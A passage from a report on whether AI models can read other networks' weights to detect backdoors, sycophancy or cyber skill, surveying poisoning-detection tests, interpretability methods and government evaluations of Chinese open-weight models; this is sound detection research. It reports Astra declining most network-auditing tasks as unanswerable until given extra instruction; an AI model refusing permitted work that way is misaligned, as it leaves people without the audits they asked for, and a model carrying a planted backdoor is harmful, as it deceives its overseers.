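Where Astra succeeded, it had found a real difference between the models but misinterpreted it. In the model poisoned throughout training, some rarely used tokens had trained vectors, while in the clean model the same tokens still had their random starting values. Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger. Their trained vectors were probably traces of the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn from the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra usually concluded, also wrongly, that the training had taught the model to stop early. Astra did not identify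 the trigger or describe the planted behaviour in any of its runs.

The first two rows of the table differ because the two poisoned models were made differently. The model poisoned throughout training came from a separate run, so its weights differed from its clean partner's everywhere. The other was the clean model with a little extra training, which made small changes spread over all the weights. Astra may therefore have been detecting an unusual training history more than a backdoor, just as the Weight Oracles reader picked up statistical signs that tend to accompany a backdoor.

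The test also gave Astra two advantages that an intelligence agency would not have: a clean model for comparison and the knowledge that one of the two models was poisoned. With a single file and no such assurance, the agency would have to decide how unusual the file must be to count as suspicious, and there are few closely related models to compare a frontier model with.

### Why two studies of sycophancy disagree

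Kundu repeated the sycophancy test with Claude Opus 5.5, on pairs of Gemma models he had fine-tuned himself. Claude picked the sycophant from the weights in all six attempts, whereas Astra had failed in all four of its attempts. If the two models were equally good at the task, all four failures would be Astra's by chance only once in 210 times (the number of ways to choose four attempts from ten). The attempts were not fully independent, because Kundu's covered only three pairs of models, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

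The two set-ups differed in several ways. Kundu used a different reader and different fine-tuned models, and his training may have left clearer marks. He trained each version for 545 steps and froze the embedding matrix, so only the roughly 100 million weights in the layers between input and output could change. He also gave Claude the embedding matrix and the vocabulary. These make the weights much easier to interpret because a reader can multiply a matrix from the middle of the model by the embedding matrix and see which words it makes more likely. Claude did this kind of work in Python, on the weights of two models that had started from the same base.

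So static inspection can sometimes identify a named behaviour in a model of 270 million parameters, at least when choosing between two candidates. The disagreement could come from how strong a trace the fine-tuning left in the weights, what the reader was given, or which reader was used, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time. Neither study tested whether a reader could judge how sycophantic a model was, which would be closer to measuring a skill.

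### Answers that come from memory

A language model's training text covers neural networks and public datasets extensively, so the model may guess correctly without learning much from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a test to separate such guesses from reading the weights. Ahmed trained image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight, with no tools and no class names. Two of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Claude named the dataset both times, with 90 and 92 per cent confidence, and correctly identified that the outputs fell into these two groups.

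Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs, so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7, where CIFAR-10 normally has animals. The network was as accurate as before. Claude again found from the weights that those four outputs belonged together, but it named them from its memory of the standard list. For example, it took output 2 for "bird" when it was now "airplane", and every pair of classes that it interpreted was wrong.

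Networks trained on less famous data gave similar results. Claude named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks that classify fast food. It mistook a satellite-image classifier, which was 99.57 per cent accurate, for a classifier of animal photographs. When Ahmed shuffled all the weights, which reduced the network's accuracy to chance, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, with 45 per cent confidence. Claude did correctly infer from running averages stored in the file that one network had stopped training after about three steps. Most of these results come from single runs.

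Kundu saw Claude fall back on the most familiar answer in other tests too. It gave English as the training language in all 15 attempts, although only one of the three models had learned English. It correctly called all ten of his untrained networks untrained. Like the spectral statistics in the previous section, Claude could tell trained networks from untrained ones in these tests but not what the trained ones had learned.

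This is a particular danger with offensive cyber capability. A reader that recognised a file as a large, recent language model could output "good at finding software flaws" because such models usually are. The answer might well be right, but it would not show that the reader had detected the skill in the weights. The test proposed in the previous section, on versions of one model with measured differences in cyber skill, would expose such a guess.

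### Clinical networks, with and without a calculator

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, ran the most carefully controlled of these experiments. They simulated 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain and trained small networks to predict which of them would die within a month. The networks with 353 or more weights had 20 inputs, made up of ten clinical facts, such as age, and ten invented laboratory values. The smaller networks had 11 inputs. The invented values made guessing from medical knowledge useless. In most of the networks, Liu and Yang planted one of two kinds of relationship. The risk either began to rise only when a certain value exceeded 6 or rose only when two values were both high.

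Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that imitated it. Liu and Yang counted a planted relationship as recovered if the effect in Astra's formula had the right sign and at least half the right strength. In some runs, Astra received the weights in the prompt and had no tools. In others, it could run Python code and call a function that returned the network's predictions, either with or without access to the weights.

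| What Astra could use | Weights in the network | Relationship recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 runs |
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 runs |
| Weights in the prompt, no tools | 3,457 | 4 of 6 runs |
| Code, weights and predictions | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 runs |
| Code and predictions only | 3,457 and 38,401 | 12 of 12 runs |

When models had no tools, repeated runs on the same network often gave quite different answers once the network had more than about a thousand weights. At 3,457 weights, Astra found the relationship between two values in only one of three runs. According to its replies, this was because it could not do enough arithmetic to calculate the network's output for many different patients, as it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the output changes near one average patient and assumed the same rates of change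 for all other patients.

This fails, for example, with the term Liu and Yang planted for two values *a* and *b*, 1.6σ(a)σ(b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−2(x − 5)</sup>) is almost 0 at 2 and almost 1 at 8. The best linear approximation at the middle, where both values are 5, is 0.4 + 0.4(a − 5) + 0.4(b − 5).

| Values of *a* and *b* | 2 and 2 | 2 and 8 | 8 and 2 | 8 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted term | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
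| Straight-line approximation | −2.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

In the planted term, raising *a* from 2 to 8 has no effect when *b* is 2 and adds 1.6 when *b* is 8. In the approximation, it adds 2.4 in both cases, so the effect of *a* no longer depends on *b*. The approximation is exact at the centre but misleading at the values that matter.

Astra could identify the function that a small network computes, even though many different weight files compute the same function, as the theory section described. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units of two 105-weight networks and reversed the signs of half of them, which changes every number in the file without changing any output. Astra found the same relationships at almost the same strengths, which were 2.35 and 1.72 before the change and 2.44 and 1.71 after it.

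When models could use code, network size did not affect the accuracy of their formulas. On networks of the same size, formulas based on predictions alone were as accurate as those written with access to the weights. Access to the weights also made no difference when Liu and Yang trained a network on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, who were about 4 per cent of the patients. Using code, Astra found the group in all six runs, including three without the weights. A script with no language model found nearly the same group in under a second, although Liu and Yang had designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

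The weights added nothing partly because 20 or fewer inputs with known ranges are easy to explore by trial. A backdoor with an unknown trigger is harder to find this way. Skill at exploiting software is not usually hidden like that, and an evaluator can test for it by giving the model a task, so Liu and Yang's result is a better guide to this skill than to backdoors. The result may not transfer to large models, whose inputs are far more varied. Liu and Yang also mention a study of radiotherapy networks by Nusrat and Nusrat, in which a reader with no tools and few queries did worse than one that read the weights. The weights seem to help when an auditor has little ability to run computations or query the network.

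Liu and Yang also found that a model needs elicitation to read weights. Under a one-sentence instruction to answer the request, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network, usually saying that the question had no unique answer. After they added a paragraph telling it to choose a reasonable interpretation and proceed, it declined none of 24. If an agency asked an AI model to inspect a file and received "cannot be determined", it would not know whether the file or the instruction was the cause.

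### How many weights a language model can take in

Reading raw numbers runs into a limit of size. Language models can process only so much text at once, an amount called the context window, which in some models is a million tokens or more. Kundu measured how many tokens it takes to print a network's weights for Claude Opus 5.5. With three decimal places it takes about 4.6 tokens per weight, and with whole numbers in units of a thousandth about 2.6. At the cheaper rate, a million-token context holds

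1,000,000 ÷ 2.63 ≈ 380,000 weights

and a model with a trillion weights would fill about 2.6 million such contexts. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would fill more than 7 million.

The main obstacle to reading a frontier model's weights with a language model is that no single context would contain enough of them to work out anything. Each of Kimi K3's experts has 3,072 hidden units. If the vectors entering an expert had only 512 entries, as in the original transformer, one matrix would have 1.57 million weights and need more than four contexts of a million tokens. The model reading the weights would have to carry notes from one context to the next about numbers whose meaning depends on the rest of the network. Money is a smaller obstacle. At the $4 per million input tokens that Kundu paid, one pass through a trillion weights would cost about $10.5 million, which a government could afford.

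Accuracy also fails long before the context window is full. Astra failed on the 3,457-weight networks, which take up about 16,000 tokens, less than 2 per cent of a million-token context. Naming the games worked on a network five times as large because it required only the layout of the first layer, while Liu and Yang's test required the whole calculation.

A language model can sometimes detect a property of another network by reading a small sample of its weights. In the Turing Institute's poisoning test, Goworek and colleagues also tried Qwen3.8-27B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and it picked the model poisoned throughout training in 23 of 28 completed runs. Runs that reached the limit of 300 steps had read about 10 million tokens, enough to cover at most 2 per cent of a 190-million-weight model. The poisoning could be detected from the vectors of a few unusual tokens alone.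 A skill like exploiting software probably draws on many parts of a model, and no one has reported a small set of weights that would reveal it.

### A reader that writes code

A reader that can run code does not have to print the weights, which weakens the context arithmetic as evidence against static inspection. It can write a program that loads every matrix, computes sums, products and eigenvalues, and returns a page of results. Astra did this with 7.2 million weights and Claude with more than 100 million in each Gemma model. A state could afford the computing. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, so a program that touches each of the 2.8 trillion once does about as much work as the model does to produce 27 tokens. Eigenvalue calculations take more computation but are still feasible for a state.

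*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has 42 tasks on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion parameters. In the ten reading tasks, an agent may analyse the weights with code but may not run the network, and the supervising software checks the arithmetic for any sequence of steps that amounts to a forward pass. The tasks include naming what a control network was trained on, locating heads that continue repeated patterns, and identifying what concept further training taught a network from the change in its weights. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. Marasini and colleagues ran GPT-6.1 Sol once per task. They scored any suspected rule-breaking as zero until a person reviews it, so the true scores may be higher.

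These results answer the objection about size for questions with a known method. There is a published calculation for copying heads, and a model can carry it out on a matrix of any size. To determine from the weights how well a model exploits software, a reader would have to invent the calculation.

Another part of WeightBench is closer to the capability question. An agent has to decide whether a language model performs badly because something blocks a skill it has, as the loops did in Qwen, or because it never learned the skill. A small edit can repair only the blocked kind. The three Claude models scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on these tasks, about what guessing would give, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.26. The distinction matters to a rival state because, until someone removes the refusals, a model that refuses cyber tasks looks the same from outside as one that can't do them. On this evidence,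 code-based inspection cannot yet tell them apart either.

### From guessing to reading in under a year

Language models have improved very quickly at reading weights. Goworek and colleagues also tested older models from the same companies on the game networks. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, guessed, answering "Freeway" for 19 of 20 networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, got 28 of 29 right. By September, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named every game and could also write working networks from scratch. The comparison with GPT-5.2, OpenAI's late-2025 model, is incomplete because most requests to it failed after long reasoning.

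Open-weight models are some way behind but also improving. Moonshot's Kimi K3 named 6 of 12 games, and its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro named 11. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did about as well on shuffled weights as on real ones, which suggests it was guessing. Willison ran Qwen3.8-27B on his laptop, and it named three games correctly, taking 46 to 65 minutes on each. Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times on each game. It was right in 38 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent on shuffled weights, so it had some ability, but much less than Willison's three successes in a row suggested.

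The gains probably came from further training of existing models. Goworek and colleagues sent the same short texts to successive models and found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra split them into identical numbers of tokens, as did three successive Claude models. Companies often change the tokenizer when they build a new model from scratch, so an unchanged tokenizer is a hint, though not proof, that they built on an existing model. The researchers suspect the gains came from practice on long coding tasks, which rewards breaking a problem into parts and reassembling them. The companies had not announced the ability before Takehi and colleagues found it, and nobody seems to have set out to produce it.

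If that is right, the skill may keep growing as companies train their models on more and harder coding work, even if nobody is trying to improve it. The best models already get full marks on the game test, so it can no longer measure this growth. Growth would appear sooner on the questions they still fail, such as what triggers a backdoor or which action hits the mole. A test of whether a reader can rank models by cyber skill would be the best measure, but none of the November studies included one.

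## Interpretability of large language models

The networks that language models read in full in the autumn of 2026 had fewer than 200,000 weights. Interpretability researchers have studied much larger models for years, using specialized tools that can show that a model represents a concept or trace how it produced a particular word. None of the methods described here has produced an estimate of how well a model performs a complicated task, and all of them involve running the model at some stage.

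### Superposition

A single hidden unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has hidden units. A feature is a property of the text, such as being in French, and the model represents it as a direction in the layer's activation vector.

Suppose a model has to store three features in only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction 120 degrees from the other two:

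cooking = (1, 0), code = (−0.5, 0.87), French = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the stored numbers and the feature's direction, then applies ReLU.

| Text | Stored numbers | Reading for cooking | Reading for code | Reading for French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recipe in English | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A Python program | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A French news story | −0.5, −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
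| A French recipe | 0.5, −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The readings are exact when one feature is present and drop to half strength when two are, so the arrangement works well for features that rarely occur together. Vectors in real models have thousands of entries, which allows a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions with much less interference than in this example.

If the first stored number is −0.5, the text could be code or French. A weight that multiplies this number therefore helps detect both, and no single weight belongs to one feature. The dot product of the cooking and code directions is also −0.5, so an analyst who multiplied the two would find a strong negative link that exists only because the features share a small space.

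In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic looked for such accidents in a real language model with only one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out every direct connection between its tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million numbers in all. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to a next token was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model counteracted this connection, so it had almost no effect on the output.

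Turner and colleagues had to run the model on about 537 million tokens of text to estimate the effect of each connection. They could then delete the 70 per cent with the least effect while raising the model's prediction error, which was about 3.3, by only 0.01. Deleting the smallest connections instead did far more damage. A connection's size sometimes indicates its importance, as it did for a feature that detects Chinese text, but an analyst can't tell from the weights alone when it does. Even after the deletions, tens of millions of connections remained for a single-layer model.

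### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover the packed features. Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vectors from one point in it. They then train the autoencoder to break each vector **x** into a long list of features **f** and rebuild it:

**f** = ReLU(E**x** + **b**)
**x̂** = D**f**

Training adjusts E, **b** and D to minimise

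‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub>)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds a penalty for every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to represent each vector with as few features as it can. In the two-number example, a good autoencoder would have three features, and the columns of D would be the three directions. Researchers, or more often a language model, then name each feature from the texts that activate it most.

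The model has to run twice for this, once to supply the vectors and once to find the texts used to name each feature. The weight file does not list the features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters.

Autoencoders lose much of what the model computes. When OpenAI replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, the modified model predicted text no better than a model trained with 10 per cent of the compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure for comparison with its own method.

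### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how the model uses them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) proposed attribution graphs, which trace the path from the words of a prompt to one output token.

The method begins with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder. It is trained to imitate the model's feedforward steps using features that are rarely active, each of which reads from one layer and can contribute to all the later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When they replaced the research model's feedforward steps with the features, the resulting model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time, in a test that excluded cases where the original gave the right token a probability above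 80 per cent.

The imitation agrees with the original model only half the time, which is too poor for studying the original, so researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and add error terms that make up the difference at every layer. They also fix the attention pattern at its values from that run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, because the error terms were computed for it.

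Next they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

A feature with activation 2 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1. On a prompt where the feature is inactive, the same weight contributes nothing and the graph omits the connection. The full graph can have millions of connections, even for a short prompt. By default the software deletes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Finally, the researchers changed some features in the original model to test the graph's predictions. The output generally shifted as predicted, with some deviations.

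In one of their examples, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for producing each word's first letter to a feature for saying "DAG". It does not show why the model attended to those three words, because the attention pattern was held fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added attention patterns to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

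Every stage of building an attribution graph uses activations. The transcoder is trained on them, the error terms and attention pattern come from running the model on one prompt, and each contribution includes an activation as a factor. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the weights between features directly, without a prompt. Interference usually made those weights harder to interpret than the graphs, but the researchers did work out how the model adds small numbers. Even there, the features came from a transcoder trained on activations.

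### How much the explanations capture

Researchers use two scores for the share of a graph that features explain. The completeness score is the share of influence on the graph's nodes that comes from features or the prompt rather than error terms, weighted by the nodes' importance. The replacement score counts only influence that travels from prompt to output without passing through any error term. It is lower because errors accumulate. If features carried 90 per cent of the influence at every step, 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent, would get through five steps without passing through an error term.

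In March 2026, *CLT-Forge* (2026) reported a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a model with around a billion parameters. In November, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reported a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for the best of four designs, averaged over 100 prompts. The set-ups differ, so the lower figures do not mean that the methods got worse. Going by the replacement scores, between a fifth and two-fifths of the influence passes through something the features do not explain.

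*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the replacement score as a measure of how well a method rebuilds a model's activations, not how well it replaces the model, so even a high score can mislead. When transcoders replaced the feedforward layers, the model's predictions differed substantially more from the original's than when the researchers kept a small number of the model's own hidden units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary hidden units describe a model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Superposition may therefore be a smaller obstacle than many researchers assumed. But Arora and colleagues also trace circuits from the model's behaviour on particular inputs, so their result does not make static inspection possible.

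Simplifying an explanation of a model so that people can read it also makes it less accurate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that in one study that built circuits from autoencoder features, the circuits small enough for people to interpret had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would mean that the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour.

These figures are for the choice of one token after a short prompt. A thousand-token reply would need a thousand graphs, and an agent attacking a network writes far more than a thousand tokens.

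### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition breaks up the weights instead of the activations, so it looks closer to static inspection. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components,

W = **u**<sub>1</sub>**v**<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup> + **u**<sub>2</sub>**v**<sub>2</sub><sup>T</sup> + …

where **v** is the direction that a component reads from the incoming activations and **u** is the direction it writes to the output.

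A matrix can be written as a sum of components in many ways. Take the matrix that leaves its two inputs unchanged, with 1, 0 in the top row and 0, 1 in the bottom row. It is the sum of two components, one for each input. It is also the sum of three components, one for each of the cooking, code and French directions, if each is scaled by two-thirds. The second sum is the better description if the model handles three kinds of text, but both sums give the same four numbers. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, make the same point in general terms and use activations to choose between the possible sums.

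Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, choose the components by running the model on text. A helper network estimates from the activations which components the model needs for each token. The researchers then train with the other components wholly or partly switched off, and penalise any change in the output. Some combinations of components to switch off are random, while an optimiser picks others to change the output as much as possible.

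The damaging combinations are there to rule out descriptions that are only lookup tables. Such a description could have a separate component for every training text, designed to reproduce the model's output on that text alone. It would look perfect with all the other components switched off, but it would not apply to any new text. Leaving some of the "unneeded" components on would spoil the output and reveal the flaw.

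The method split 24 weight matrices in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active components. The model needed about 205 of them for a typical token. The measure of how much this decomposition captures is the share of the original training compute that would produce a model that predicts text equally well.

| Components left on | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|
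| All of them | 82% |
| The needed ones, plus random amounts of the rest | 27% |
| Only those rated as needed, under several definitions | 8–12% |

This measure is harsh because a small rise in prediction error corresponds to a large share of the compute. The error rose from 2.71 to only 2.72 in the top row and to between 2.94 and 3.02 in the bottom row. A longer search for damaging combinations found some that changed the output drastically, which is a more serious weakness. Bushnaq and colleagues say they don't yet know how well a faithful description should resist such combinations.

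They used the components to trace how the model chooses between "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, and changed its predictions of emoticons by editing one component by hand. They describe their explanations as incomplete because they have not worked out how the components interact inside the hidden units. They also left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. Kimi K3 has about 42,000 times as many parameters as the model they studied.

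Cao and colleagues got the approach to work on Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, but decomposed only one of its weight matrices. Their method learns the components and a set of activation features together, using activations from 2 billion tokens. To check whether the components made sense, they showed a language model four texts on which one component was active and one text on which a different component was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing and 22 per cent when the components came from Bushnaq and colleagues' method on the same matrix.

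The only whole model they decomposed was GPT-2 small, from 2019, which they split into 442,368 components. In it they found a mechanism that other researchers had already identified. Given a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the model detects that "Tom" appears twice, suppresses attention to it and predicts "Anna". When they removed one pair of components from the weights, most of that suppression disappeared. This is good evidence that the model uses these components. But they knew in advance what to look for, and several of the components they found are still only partly understood.

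### Models trained to be readable

Researchers can also train a model whose weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each hidden unit then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

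The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do each task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 9 connections. One hidden unit detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention step copies that record to the end of the string.

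For another task, the circuit showed that the model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause the mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar skill. Understanding the mechanism let the researchers predict behaviour they had not yet seen, which is what an inspector would want from interpretability. But the prediction concerned one particular error in a choice between two options, and interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day.

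Finding the circuits required running the model on examples of each task. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that the quotation-mark circuit could be understood without examples. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which belong to the circuit. The main parts of the list-nesting circuit have 283 connections, plus another 1,217 from related units, and they think tracing it without examples would be difficult.

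The method can help interpret an existing ordinary model only if researchers train a sparse model alongside it and learn to translate between the two. Gao and colleagues did this for two simple behaviours in a four-layer model, with preliminary results. They conclude that fully interpreting a frontier model this way is infeasible, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability.

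Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured how many individual weights can be interpreted in weight-sparse and ordinary models. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule still worked on new text. About 15 per cent of the nonzero weights passed in Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6 per cent in another sparse model, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary models. Even this method relies on running the model, because each rule describes when a weight affects the model's predictions on text.

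### Features for exploits and skill at exploiting

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, that were active on code with security flaws. When they forced one of these features to a high value, the model wrote flawed code. Developers also use probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. A simple probe computes **w** · **x** + b for an activation vector **x** and flags the text if the result is above a threshold. Anthropic announced six new probes for detecting cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

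Neither kind of tool measures how good a model is at attacking software. The two-number model above has a feature for code that gives the correct reading for every Python program, but it cannot write code. A language model needs to recognise security flaws to predict the next word of a security bulletin, so even a model that is bad at hacking probably has a feature for them. Templeton and colleagues' experiment shows that this feature affects what the model writes, but writing flawed code is much easier than finding and exploiting a flaw in someone else's program.

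Offensive skill also depends on abilities that have nothing to do with security. Finding a feature for exploits would not reveal general weaknesses, such as the poor use of time that held back gpt-oss. The British government tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that would very probably both contain such a feature, yet one finished the 32-step attack twice as often as the other.

Some methods do link weights to broad abilities. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, which finds autoencoder features for a concept, such as biological toxins, and edits the weight vectors that activate them. This reduces the model's accuracy on questions about the concept to near chance but leaves its general abilities intact. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim cite a 2026 study by Orgad and colleagues in which generating harmful text depended on a small set of weights that researchers could remove.

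These results suggest that broad abilities are sometimes concentrated enough to locate in a model's weights. Researchers could plausibly locate the weights behind exploit writing in the same way. However, both studies started with a chosen behaviour and then searched for the weights behind it. Removing those weights shows that the model needs them for the behaviour, but not how well the model performs it. Measuring how much ability the model had, and how much it lost, still requires testing it before and after the edit.

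Researchers could also look for a pattern, such as the number or strength of security features, that predicts cyber scores across many models. The pattern would have to hold for models outside the sample, where several of the weight-based detectors in the earlier sections failed.

### How far the field can go

Researchers disagree about whether anyone will ever be able to read a large model completely. In 2026 Turner and colleagues at Anthropic described the ambition as reading a network "the way we read a computer program", but their results were mixed. They doubted that deleting accidental connections would be enough, and hoped to find a better set of basic units in which most of the remaining connections would also be unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues, also in 2026, described how one could in principle combine explanations of single texts into explanations of behaviours and eventually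 into a complete account of the model. They were unsure whether their current components were reliable enough.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI suggested in November 2025 that the field could build a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and learn from them what mechanisms to look for in larger ones. They also wrote that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit what interpretability can achieve. Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath, writing on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, compare the work to biology, because nobody designed the mechanisms inside a model or an organism. On that view, researchers can discover a great deal about a model without ever having the equivalent of a program's source code.

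The experiments so far fit the biological comparison better. Researchers have convincingly explained how models handle quotation marks, pronouns and acronyms, but not how they do any task that takes a person an hour. That could change, since the methods are improving quickly. Parameter decomposition, for example, had not been applied to a complete language model before April 2026.

Barez and colleagues distinguish "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete causal account, from "pragmatic" interpretability, which uses partial knowledge for immediate purposes and is judged by performance on test tasks. They recommend the ambitious kind for guaranteeing that a harmful behaviour is absent, and an upper bound on a model's cyber skill would be such a guarantee. However, they rate the ambitious approach as unlikely to scale well to large models, and in November 2026 its results still came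 mainly from small, controlled experiments.

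## What governments learn from rival models with public weights

China's leading AI companies publish the weights of many of their models, so the American government can download them, study them for as long as it likes and run them on its own machines, as a state could with stolen weights. Government evaluators have therefore had the chance to judge cyber skill from the weights without running the models. The evaluations that American and British agencies published between September 2025 and July 2026 all took their cyber results from running the models.

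### How governments tested the Chinese models

The White House has directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate China's most advanced models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

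Later evaluations added more models and harder tasks. The table gives some of their cyber scores, in per cent, next to the best American score in the same comparison.

| Published | Chinese model | Benchmark | Score | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Cybench | 40.0 | 73.5 (GPT-5) |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench | 50.5 | 66.7 (Claude Opus 4) |
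| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 71 (GPT-5.5) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 70.5 (GPT-5.5) |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench | 21.4 | 57.2 (Mythos Preview) |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | 32.2 | 76.2 (average of the top models) |

The first two rows come from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The third comes from CAISI (2026), which estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks. The GLM-5.2 rows come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company. The last row comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), which reports on a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

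CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. ExploitBench has 41 tasks, each built on a recent flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, so a score of 32 per cent doesn't mean that a third of the attacks succeeded. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never reached the most serious milestone, running any code it chose on the target. The strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

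The public weights of GLM-5.2 were useful to CAISI because they let it run the model without going through Z.ai. CAISI downloaded them from Hugging Face, put them on rented servers and used the settings Z.ai recommends. It ran the model at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. To check that neither the set-up nor the lower precision had damaged the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test. It then gave the model a simple scaffold and a fixed budget, which for ExploitBench was 300 messages per task.

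To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that model *i* solves task *j* with probability

p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

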